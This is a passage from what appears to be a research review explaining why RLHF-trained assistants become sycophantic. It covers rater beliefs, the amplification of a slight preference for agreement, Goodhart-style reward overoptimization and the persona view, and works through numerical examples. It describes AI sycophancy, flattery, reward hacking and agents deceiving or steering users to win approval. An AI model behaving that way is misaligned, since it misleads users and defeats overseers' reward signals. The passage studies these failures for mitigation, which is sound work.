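The developer could make the correction instead. Lang and colleagues show that if the developer knows B, the rater's belief given each observation, then the rater's choices determine the true objective G up to a constant and an *ambiguity*. The ambiguity is the set of all changes to G that would leave every expected value the rater computes unchanged. In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the choices fix only an average of the values of those two outcomes. An objective that greatly overvalues successful installations with error messages switched off can therefore fit the data perfectly. In another of their examples there is no ambiguity, and the developer can recover G exactly. In tests on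 four toy cases, a learner that took the rater's limited view into account found the best policy in three, while ordinary RLHF found it in none.

If no ambiguity remains, small mistakes about B lead to only small mistakes about G. But developers would still have to describe what raters believe, and people don't hold probabilities over everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré therefore model a rater's beliefs as a short list of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If the hand is only in front of the ball but the rater approves because they think the hand has grasped it, the developer can credit the approval to grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to supply the features, but have not tried it.

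For sycophancy, this kind of correction would have to separate raters' wish for true answers from their trust in users. Even with a perfect correction, the developer would learn only the raters' objective, which is to get true answers. The assistant would still have to know which answers are true.

### What better checking should change

If raters reward agreement only because they can't tell what is true, then giving them a search tool, more time or a verified reference answer should reduce the reward for agreeing with mistaken users. With enough of this help, raters should penalize such agreement. Raters who know that an answer is false and still prefer it must be rewarding something else, such as kindness.

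A drop in sycophancy would be harder to interpret, because giving raters a reference answer also corrects those who held the misconception themselves. The two accounts are easier to tell apart on questions where raters start with no opinion. If self-agreement explains sycophancy, raters should show no preference for the user's view on these questions, but if they take the user's word as evidence, this is where they should rely on it most.

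If this view is right, sycophancy should also be worst where answers are hardest to check. The rice example from Sharma and colleagues fits this view poorly, since anyone can look up the largest producer in a minute. The view can explain GPT-4's switch to India only if raters seldom looked such things up, or if the model carried over a habit from questions they couldn't check.

Better tools also have limits. Christiano and colleagues accept that extra cameras would help to guard the diamond, but expect that a capable enough system could find plans that fool all of them. For agents that carry out long tasks, it helps to check the work as well as the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, reduced deception in small models by training a monitor to examine the full record of what an agent did. Checking every answer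 equally often would remove the advantage that agreeable answers get from being checked less. But in the theory of *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, the model then exaggerates instead, because a source as reliable as advertised would give bold answers.

Raters can't see some of an answer's consequences because they haven't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes information that an assistant withholds during a conversation from consequences that a person mispredicts when judging the conversation. A fact-checker can check a user's market figures, but a user who gets an enthusiastic answer about a business plan will click thumbs-up long before the business succeeds or fails.

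## The view that optimization amplifies a small preference for agreement

On this view, even a slight preference for agreement among raters can produce a very sycophantic assistant, because optimization can turn small differences in reward into large differences in behavior. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. Their theory takes the preference as given, so it is compatible with both earlier explanations. The same mathematics applies whether raters share the user's misconception, cannot tell that it is false, or simply like the kinder reply.

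### From reward to behavior

Take a prompt x on which the user is wrong, and write k for 1/β, so that k measures optimization pressure directly. The earlier formula for the ideal trained model then becomes

π_k(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(k · r(x, y)) / Z

Z is the average of exp(k · r) over the starting model's responses. Now let g(y) be 1 if a response agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The trained model's average of g is E₀[g · exp(k · r)]/Z, where E₀ is an average over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old average gives the change in how often the model agrees:

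E_k[g] − E₀[g] = Cov₀(g, exp(k · r)) / Z

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(k · r) among the starting model's responses. The same formula holds for any other feature of a response, such as length.

Because g is either 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(k · r) among agreeing and correcting responses. Then

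new share − p = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Agreement grows if m₁ is larger than m₀ and shrinks if m₁ is smaller. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time, and it approaches zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees. In this theory, training changes how often the model gives answers it already gives, so it can't amplify agreement with a mistake the model never endorses.

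When pressure is weak, exp(k · r) is close to 1 + k · r, and the formula becomes

new share − p ≈ k · p(1 − p) · (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The difference in the last bracket is the reward tilt. When optimization pressure is weak, its sign alone determines whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic on that prompt.

### How far a slight preference goes

If raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one in 62% of comparisons, whichever pair they see, a Bradley-Terry model assigns every agreeing response a reward ln(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, higher than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5k), where k is the strength of optimization.

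| Pressure k | Odds multiplied by | Model that starts at 30% | Model that starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.7 | 54% | 3% |
| 4 | 7.4 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 148 | 98% | 60% |

At a pressure of 4, the first model agrees with mistaken users about 75% of the time, although raters preferred the correction in 38% of comparisons. The second model agrees only 7% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a starting model's confidence in its own knowledge effectively eliminates amplification. This conclusion is nearly right at pressures of 2 and 4.

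At higher pressure, even a model that rarely agreed at first will agree often. Each unit of k raises both models' log-odds of agreeing by the same half point, so a low starting rate delays the increase without preventing it. A model that starts at 1% reaches one half at a pressure of about 9, and one that starts at 0.1% gets there at about 14. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers usually set the penalty coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a pressure of 10 to 100. The paper calculates that at a pressure of 10, a response preferred by 80% of raters would make up 99.9999% of the ideal model's output. Real training only approximates that ideal, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the change than to its size in practice.

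Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because its single coefficient controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers remain. They propose separate coefficients, with α governing variety. For two possible answers, the new odds of agreement are

(old odds)^(β/α) × (0.62/0.38)^(1/α)

With β = 0.1 and α = 1, the model that started at 30% would end at 60% instead of 98%. But the model that started at 1% would end at 51%, not far below the 60% it reaches under the ordinary penalty. The change keeps the model closer to the raters' split, which helps little when 62% of their choices favor the false answer. Slocum and colleagues designed the method to preserve diversity and did not test it on sycophancy.

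Best-of-N works on ranks instead of scores. Let U(y) be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than y. A response y wins if the other N − 1 draws all fall at or below it, which has probability U(y)^(N−1). The change in agreement is

new share − p = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

This result describes best-of-N exactly, whereas the exponential formula describes an optimum that training may not reach. If every agreeing response outscores every correcting one, by any margin, best-of-N returns agreement whenever at least one of the N drafts agrees. With N = 4, a model that initially agrees 30% of the time goes to 76%, the same as at a pressure of 4 in the table. A model that starts at 1% goes to only 4% with N = 4, and to 27.5% with N = 32. Best-of-N can never multiply the share of agreeing answers by more than N.

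### From raters' choices to the reward tilt

A reward tilt between agreeing and correcting responses has to come from comparisons that include one of each, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. Their measure of raters' bias, described earlier and written here as B, is the average log-odds that the agreeing response wins a mixed pair.

Suppose some set of scores reproduces raters' choice probabilities exactly. With unlimited data and no restriction on its scores, the reward model will learn that set, so its score difference on each pair will equal the pair's log-odds. Averaging over mixed pairs then gives a reward tilt equal to B. In the worked example, every mixed pair has log-odds of about 0.5, so the reward tilt and B are both about 0.5.

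Sometimes no set of reward scores can match the raters' preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses, two that agree (a and b) and two that correct (c and d). Raters prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. A reward model that matched these choices would have to score b above d, d above c, and c above b, which is impossible. The bias statistic B is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a tilt of −0.07. Weak optimization would therefore reduce sycophancy, even though a positive B suggests an increase.

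*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that shares two authors with Shapira's paper, gives a result that helps explain this. An unrestricted Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, the Borda count described earlier. The 98% win of b over d equals 3.9 in log-odds and dominates B, but it counts for at most one in an average win rate. Response c has the highest average win rate of the four and makes up three quarters of the corrections, so the fitted reward leans toward correcting.

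Such reversals require a bad enough fit. If ε is the average error in the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities there lie between δ and 1 − δ, then

reward tilt ≥ B − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

When B is 0.49 and all probabilities are between 10% and 90%, an average error below 4.4 percentage points guarantees a tilt toward agreement. If probabilities can range from 5% to 95%, the limit falls to 2.3 points.

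Developers can also enlarge the preference for agreement before optimization starts by reducing several raters' judgments to a single majority label. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems do this. If five independent raters each prefer agreement with probability 62%, the majority prefers it 72% of the time, and the inferred gap nearly doubles to 0.93. At a pressure of 4, the model that started at 30% would then agree 95% of the time instead of 76%.

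Reward models may also exaggerate a bias while learning it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared how strongly several superficial features of responses predict the choices of trained preference models and of people. The average correlation was +0.36 for the models and −0.12 for people. A reward model's bias can therefore be larger than the labels justify, or have the opposite sign. The theory excludes both possibilities because it assumes that the reward model fits the labels perfectly.

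### When averages give the wrong direction

As an earlier example showed, B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons, so a majority preference for agreement does not guarantee amplification. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate below 100%, even with a perfectly fitted reward model. Their construction splits agreeing responses into a typical group that usually wins and a rare group that almost always loses. Because log-odds have no lower limit, the rare group's strongly negative values can outweigh the typical group's moderately positive ones.

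Suppose three quarters of agreeing responses beat corrections 82.5% of the time, and the remaining quarter, which might be rude or garbled, win only 0.5% of the time. Agreement still wins 62% of comparisons, as in the earlier example, but the tilt is now

0.75 × 1.55 − 0.25 × 5.29 = −0.16

Very weak optimization would make this model less sycophantic, but agreement increases above a pressure of only about 0.04, and at a pressure of 1 it has risen from 30% to 60%. Training removes the garbled agreeing answers first, leaving the ones that raters prefer to corrections. The counterexample therefore disproves the weak-pressure rule but gives little reason to expect less sycophancy under realistic pressure. It also becomes implausible when the preference for agreement is strong. If agreement won 90% of comparisons, a negative tilt would require the disfavored responses in such a construction to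 win no more than about one comparison in 10¹⁹.

Strong pressure can reverse the direction of the change in agreement for a related reason. As pressure rises, agreement changes at a rate equal to the covariance between agreement and reward *in the model as trained so far*. That model increasingly gives only the highest-scoring responses of each kind, so the direction comes to depend on how the best agreeing and correcting answers score rather than on their average scores.

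In another of Shapira and colleagues' constructions, every agreeing response scores 1, while most corrections score 0 and a few score very high. If 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0, the average correction scores 0.03 and the tilt is +0.97. The middle column below shows what happens in this case to a model that starts at 30% agreement. The right-hand column shows the reverse case, in which every correction scores 1, 1% of agreeing responses score 3, and the rest score 0.

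| Pressure k | Agreement, with a few excellent corrections | Agreement, with a few excellent agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 9% | 64% |
| 4 | 1% | 93% |

A developer who looked only at average rewards would predict the wrong direction at a pressure of 3 in both columns. The right-hand case is more worrying because light training would seem to reduce sycophancy. It is unclear how often real rewards behave like this. The score distributions that Shapira and colleagues plot for three randomly chosen prompts are skewed to differing degrees, and this kind of irregularity could produce a reversal.

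### A penalty on agreement

If a tilt in the reward causes the increase, developers can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, in KL divergence, among all those that agree with mistaken users no more often than the starting model does. There is exactly one, and ordinary training produces it if each agreeing response loses λ points, where

λ = max{0, (1/k) · ln(m₁/m₀)}

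The penalty multiplies m₁ by exp(−kλ), and this value of λ makes the result equal to m₀, so the two kinds of response gain equally from training. In the 62% example, λ is 0.5 at every pressure. The penalty stops sycophancy from growing but doesn't reduce its starting level, so the model that started at 30% stays at 30%.

Calculating λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts. Suppose half of the prompts have a reward gap of 1, the other half have no gap, and the model initially agrees 30% of the time on both halves. At a pressure of 4, a shared penalty of about 0.71 holds the average at 30%, but the model then agrees 58% of the time on the first half and 2% on the second.

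Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tried a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognize sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activations, and subtracted the probe's score from the reward. They then asked for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N increased toward 32, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely with the plain reward and less closely with the penalized reward.

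The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, because optimization can still amplify agreement that the detector misses. In the earlier example, the model agrees 30% of the time and the reward gap is 0.5. If the detector misses one in ten agreeing answers, perhaps because the agreement is only implied, those answers start as 3% of the model's output. Even with the penalty, they grow to 19% at a pressure of 4 and to 82% at a pressure of 10. Shapira and colleagues warn of this kind of exploitation, since users often only hint at their views and soft endorsement is hard to tell from neutrality.

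Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of the problem in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, where they trained models with a five-term reward. They made the agreement penalty cover hedging as well as endorsement of the user's opinion, because noncommittal answers could score moderately well on the other terms. One training run without a minimum length still collapsed into short hedges, averaging under 60 tokens by step 400. After they fixed this, the method reduced sycophancy in all five base models they report on. A penalty on agreement can evidently work, but it needed several other terms to keep the models from getting around it.

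The detector also has to identify when the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues apply the penalty only to prompts that contain a false view, because a penalty on all agreement would teach the assistant to contradict users who are right. Developers who can reliably identify false views could often reward the correct answer directly.

### Where real training departs from the theory

The theorems assume that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and can give any response any score, and that the assistant reaches the exact optimum for a fixed reward. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that limited data, limited model capacity and flaws in the reward could all change the predicted effects.

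The theory also doesn't explain why raters prefer agreement. If they choose it 62% of the time, B is about 0.5 whether they do so out of belief, ignorance or kindness. Nor does it explain why the starting model agrees 30% of the time rather than 1%, although that starting rate makes a large difference to the outcome.

A less obvious idealization is that the model adjusts its answers to each prompt separately. A real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one set of questions can change its behavior on very different ones. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, an open model that became much more likely to abandon its answers when challenged during DPO. An AI judge flagged fewer than 1% of the training examples as sycophantic, and found more of them among the rejected responses than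 among the chosen ones. If sycophancy comes from optimization amplifying raters' preference for agreement, this data gave it very little to amplify.

In that experiment, lowering the learning rate reduced sycophancy only by making the model learn less of the other things DPO was teaching, and subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward for each response did no better. Fel and colleagues had more success penalizing how much the model's preference between two responses depended on an internal direction associated with sycophancy. This kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving most of the gains in ability. The amplification theory may still hold for data in which raters visibly favor agreement, but OLMo became more sycophantic without such a preference in its individual training examples.

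## The view that sycophancy comes from over-optimizing a flawed proxy

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality developers want. Among ordinary answers, a higher score usually means a better answer. But optimizing hard for the score pushes the assistant toward the highest-scoring answers, and some of those score well for bad reasons, such as flattery. On this view, an assistant can become sycophantic even if raters' choices don't favor agreement, as seems to have happened with OLMo.

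The general principle is Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy equals the goal plus noise. Picking the highest score favors noise as well as real quality, so the winner's quality is usually lower than its score. If the score contains a small bonus for agreement, the winners will also be more agreeable than average. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable with any inexact measure.

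In extremal Goodhart, a proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among the answers raters compared, slightly warmer ones may have been slightly better. A reward model that learned "warmer is better" will give its top scores to gushing praise, even though raters saw no answers like that.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an optimizer changes something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. Users are often right, so correct answers often agree with them. Rewriting an answer to agree with the user can therefore raise its score without making it correct.

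Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The standard example is a story from colonial India, where people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An assistant capable of planning might similarly gain approval by steering users toward opinions it can then endorse.

### Two gaps between the score and what matters

The reward model can be wrong about what raters prefer. Raters might be indifferent to an opening compliment, while the reward model scores it highly because it happened to appear in many winning answers. The preference models mentioned earlier made this kind of error when they favored superficial features that people slightly disliked.

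Raters can also prefer answers that don't serve them later, as with the enthusiastic answer about a business plan. A reward model that predicted such preferences perfectly could still train the assistant to flatter.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured only errors in predicting the labels. They acknowledge that the labels can also differ from what people intend, which their experiments do not capture.

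### When quality and agreeableness rise together

Suppose each draft answer has a quality Q and an agreeableness A, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. The reward model scores the draft as

U = Q + A/2

The variance of U is 1.25, so a draft with score u has these expected values:

E[Q | U = u] = u/1.25 = 0.8u

E[A | U = u] = 0.5u/1.25 = 0.4u

The highest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the best score among 16 drafts averages about 1.77 × √1.25 = 1.97. Best-of-16 raises quality by about 1.6 and agreeableness by about 0.8, and best-of-256 raises them by about 2.5 and 1.3. The assistant becomes steadily more sycophantic while its answers improve, so a developer who tracked only quality would miss the increase in sycophancy.

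*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to overcome, because Bayes' rule corrects for the noise. Here, the expected quality under Bayes' rule is 0.8 times the score. This corrects the quality estimate, but the same draft still ranks first because every score shrinks by the same proportion.

Agreeableness may do harm that Q leaves out. If each point of it costs h points of overall value, then value changes by (0.8 − 0.4h)u. Value rises at every N when h is below 2 and falls from the start when h is above 2, but it never rises and then falls. With normal distributions like these, a downturn requires harm that grows faster than agreeableness does. Let overall value be Q − 1.5A², so that harm grows with the square of the distance from the right level of warmth:

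| Drafts N | Rise in quality | Rise in agreeableness | Change in overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.8 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 0.8 | +0.9 |
| 256 | 2.5 | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| 4,096 | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

Overall value peaks at around 12 drafts. A similar pattern is plausible for flattery, since one compliment too many does little harm but endorsing a delusion can do a great deal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case in which the goal and the proxy's error are both normally distributed and may be correlated. If the goal varies more than the error, selecting answers with ever higher scores keeps raising the goal's value. But among the selected answers, the correlation between score and goal falls toward zero, so the score no longer helps distinguish the best ones. They call this combination benign.

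### Over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of them. When they optimized against a proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing.

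With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the change in gold score:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

A larger α means faster gains early on, and a larger β means they run out sooner. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. They attribute the downturn mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent normal noise alone cannot cause a downturn.

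Larger proxies and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. A larger assistant gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The KL penalty acted like early stopping. It ended the drift sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. These methods over-optimize too, even though they don't train a separate reward model.

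More recent work relates the safe amount of optimization to the amount of data. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimization brings no more gain and risks a decline. Squaring the number of comparisons doubles the useful K but raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The predicted dependence on M closely fit their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons.

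None of these studies measured sycophancy. The 2022 gold model was trained on human comparisons, so it may also have given higher scores to answers that agreed with the user. In that case, sycophancy could have increased while the gold score was still rising.

### Why the highest scores mislead

A proxy's errors matter most among the answers that optimization steers a model toward. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares proxies that reverse the ranking of the best answers with proxies that reverse the ranking of the worst, and concludes that over-optimization comes mainly from errors in ranking the best answers.

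*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example. A model produces a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 49% of the time and a bad one 2% of the time, with true values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their reward scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward looks informative because score and value are positively correlated across the model's output, but the bad answer has the highest score. If the bad answer is the flattering one, best-of-8 sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of eight answers, returns it 15% of the time and raises the average value from 0.74 to 0.82. Best-of-100 returns it 87% of the time, and the average drops to 0.47.

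*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that training can also stall near a bad answer that doesn't earn the highest reward, if its reward is above the model's current average. A polite but empty agreement with the user could stall training in this way.

The danger is greatest when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty then offers no protection. A model can shift probability toward answers scoring above a very high threshold t until they make up a share c/t of its output. These answers add about c or more to the average reward, however high t is. With heavy tails, such answers were never extremely rare, so the KL cost of the shift approaches zero as t grows. The average reward can therefore become arbitrarily large while true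 value stays at its starting level. If the errors favored flattery, the resulting assistant might seem unchanged in most answers but be absurdly flattering in a few.

Training does not necessarily find such a solution, and Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in practice. One open reward model's scores for realistic text were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of more than 13.

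They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, loosening the penalty keeps improving true value. They therefore suggest that the downturn of 2022 occurred because errors depend on quality. Suppose a reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but erratic about those within one standard deviation of average. Nearly all the highest scores will then belong to middling answers whose errors happened to raise their scores, so selecting only the very highest scores can't lift quality beyond that band. Errors in the squared-harm example similarly depend on quality, because the score overstates value most for the most excessively agreeable answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest for the worst answers and optimization drives true value to its minimum.

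Even normally distributed scores can produce a downturn if bad answers vary more than good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate that the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations of the scores for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If correct answers lead by one point on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, wrong answers catch up at about 7 drafts. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it takes about 3,000.

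On math and coding problems, Yano and colleagues found that correct answers had higher average scores and that wrong answers' scores often varied more. Nobody knows whether the same is true of answers that endorse a user's mistake, but it might be, since these range from reluctant agreement to enthusiastic praise.

### How this differs from amplifying what raters like

The amplification theory assumes that the reward model has learned raters' preferences faithfully. In the two-normals example, the half-weight on agreeableness could be the reward model's mistake or the raters' actual preference. The answers would look identical, but the remedies would differ. If raters care only about quality, a better reward model might cut the weight from 0.5 to 0.1, and best-of-16 would then raise agreeableness by less than 0.2 instead of 0.8. But if raters really do give agreeableness half the weight of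 quality, a better reward model will only learn that weight more precisely.

Early stopping works best when problems appear late in optimization, as in the squared-harm example. It helps less with regressional Goodhart, even when the reward model is the cause. In that case, agreeableness rises half as much as quality at every N, so avoiding one point of agreeableness means giving up two points of quality. The lower learning rate in the OLMo experiment involved a similar trade-off.

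If raters prefer agreeable answers, a developer can't use their judgments to decide when to stop optimizing. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores to choose the best N. If the "true" scores come from raters who prefer agreement, the method will choose an N that suits that preference. Yano and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't need true scores, but it assumes that the higher-scoring group of answers is the correct one, which fails when the reward favors agreement with mistakes.

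Collecting new comparisons on the trained model's own answers has the same limit. Raters who see gushing praise for the first time can reject it, which corrects an extremal error. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, repeating this process raises the final gold score but does not correct regressional errors. It also would not remove a preference that the raters share.

A developer could show new raters answers from early and late in training. If errors in the reward model caused the sycophancy, the new raters should prefer the earlier answers. If training faithfully amplified raters' tastes, the new raters should prefer the later ones, and the developer would have to measure how users fare afterward to detect the harm.

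### Whether comparisons can ever be enough

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, makes a stronger claim about sycophancy: "No amount of preference data can eliminate this problem." When raters choose the better of two answers, they combine their judgments of accuracy, tone, detail and much else into a single choice. Agreement with the user correlates with perceived quality, so these choices still favor it, and collecting more comparisons only repeats the bias. Cheng would rather collect prohibitions, such as a rule against contradicting established facts. Each prohibition permanently excludes some answers, and with enough of them, nearly everything left should be acceptable.

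Cheng is right that collecting more comparisons isn't enough. If raters favor agreement, more of their comparisons will only reinforce that preference in the reward model. But Cheng's paper is a position paper without experiments, and losing information doesn't have to produce a bias toward agreement. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy with the same error for every answer still ranks them all correctly. Comparisons can also teach a model to correct false claims if raters choose the corrections. If well-informed raters rejected agreement with a false claim 80% of the time, then by the amplification formula, a pressure of 4 would reduce a model's rate of agreement from 30% to below 1%.

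Cheng's main example of training by prohibition, constitutional AI, also relies on comparisons between responses. Prohibitions also suit some forms of sycophancy better than others. A rule can forbid endorsing a false date, but how much praise is too much depends on the person and the work, and Cheng concedes that prohibitions may not work for tone. Even for plain facts, someone has to decide what counts as an error, and a rater who shares the user's misconception will mark the correction as false whether they are comparing two answers or looking for errors in one.

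## The view that the model is playing an agreeable character

The explanations so far trace sycophancy to the reward: to raters' choices, the reward model that learns from them, or how hard developers optimize. Another view starts with the base model, a network that has learned to continue any document, including the words of many kinds of people, some of them agreeable. On this view, an assistant's answers are what the network predicts one such agreeable character, its persona, would say.

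The view has two versions. In the first, a model can agree with users without being rewarded for it, because text that states a view tends to be followed by text that shares it. In the second, training selects a persona, and the answers that raters approve are evidence that the assistant is a character eager to please.

### Agreement as the likely next line

The first version comes from simulator theory. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a base model as a simulator that can play an unlimited range of characters, an idea they credit to the pseudonymous writer janus. The simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own, though its characters can appear to have them, and it can continue a flatterer's lines as readily as a critic's. To turn it into a simple assistant, a developer puts a hidden script before the user's message that describes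 a helpful AI and includes some sample dialogue. The model then produces what that character would plausibly say next.

Shanahan and colleagues compare the character to the secret object in a game of 20 questions. A chatbot that agrees to think of an object gives answers that fit its earlier ones, without ever picking an object. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. The assistant's character is similarly a set of candidates that each line of the conversation narrows. The user writes half of those lines, and so can change the character without meaning to.

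*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) shows on a small scale how a text predictor comes to track an author's beliefs. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles from an imaginary encyclopedia, each written by a single author whose type was not labeled. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors another, and type O authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. A simple classifier could still identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for type A articles, it produced type A statements 89% of the time.

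A short calculation shows why this looks like agreement. Suppose the two sets of statements are equally large and don't overlap, and authors choose statements at random from what they believe. Before an article begins, the next statement is equally likely to come from either set. After one statement from set A, the author can't be type B, and is twice as likely to be type A as type O. The next statement then comes from set A with probability

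2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 83%

After two statements from set A, the figure is 90%. No rater has rewarded the network; it continues the view already expressed in the text because doing so predicts the text better.

The answers of larger models of that period also varied with the kind of author a prompt implied. Andreas describes tests by Lin and colleagues that used questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of answers were truthful. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith," and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts included information about the test questions. A user who states a misconception may affect answers in the same way as the conspiracy theories did.

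If the model is playing an agreeable character, it agrees with a user's mistake by continuing as someone who shares it. Andreas points out that to continue a sentence about the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, a model has to predict what else a person with that belief would think. A character who sincerely shared a user's mistake should therefore make related mistakes that the user never mentioned, whereas a flatterer would endorse the stated mistake but could answer the related questions correctly.

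### Why a text predictor should expect this assistant to agree

Each article in the encyclopedia has one author, whereas a conversation has two. People usually agree with themselves, but a reply comes from somebody else, and many replies on the web are corrections or insults. So a text predictor should predict agreement from the assistant only if the assistant seems like someone who tends to agree.

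Suppose 60% of the exchanges in a model's training text took place among like-minded people, where replies agree with the first speaker 90% of the time. The rest took place in settings such as debate forums, where replies agree 30% of the time. Given only an opinion, the model should predict agreement 66% of the time. If the prompt implies an 80% chance of a debate-like setting, the figure falls to 42%. Simulator theory by itself therefore predicts agreement in some settings and disagreement in others.

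It is unclear whether the character an assistant plays would tend to agree with users. Shanahan and colleagues note that companies try to make their assistants friendly, helpful and polite, which suggests agreement, but a knowledgeable character should correct mistakes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, describes work by Lu and colleagues that located the assistant among other characters in models' internal activity and found it close to helpful, professional human types. This doesn't settle the question either, because such professionals include both doctors who contradict their patients and salespeople who avoid contradicting their customers.

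According to the essay *LLMs roleplay characters*, most companies listed the behavior they wanted (cheerful, friendly, helpful, truthful, and never embarrassing to the company) and left the base model to infer what kind of person acts that way. The result was a character who always talks in a customer-service voice. People in customer service have good reason to avoid contradicting customers, so a model that predicts what they would say might avoid it too.

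In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) traces the problem to how little developers specified about the character. According to a summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the original training data contained nothing about helpful AI assistants, so instructions and training only loosely constrained the character. Its full traits emerged later, as text about chatbots entered the training data for the next models. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* acknowledges that even the people who shape the character don't fully know who it is.

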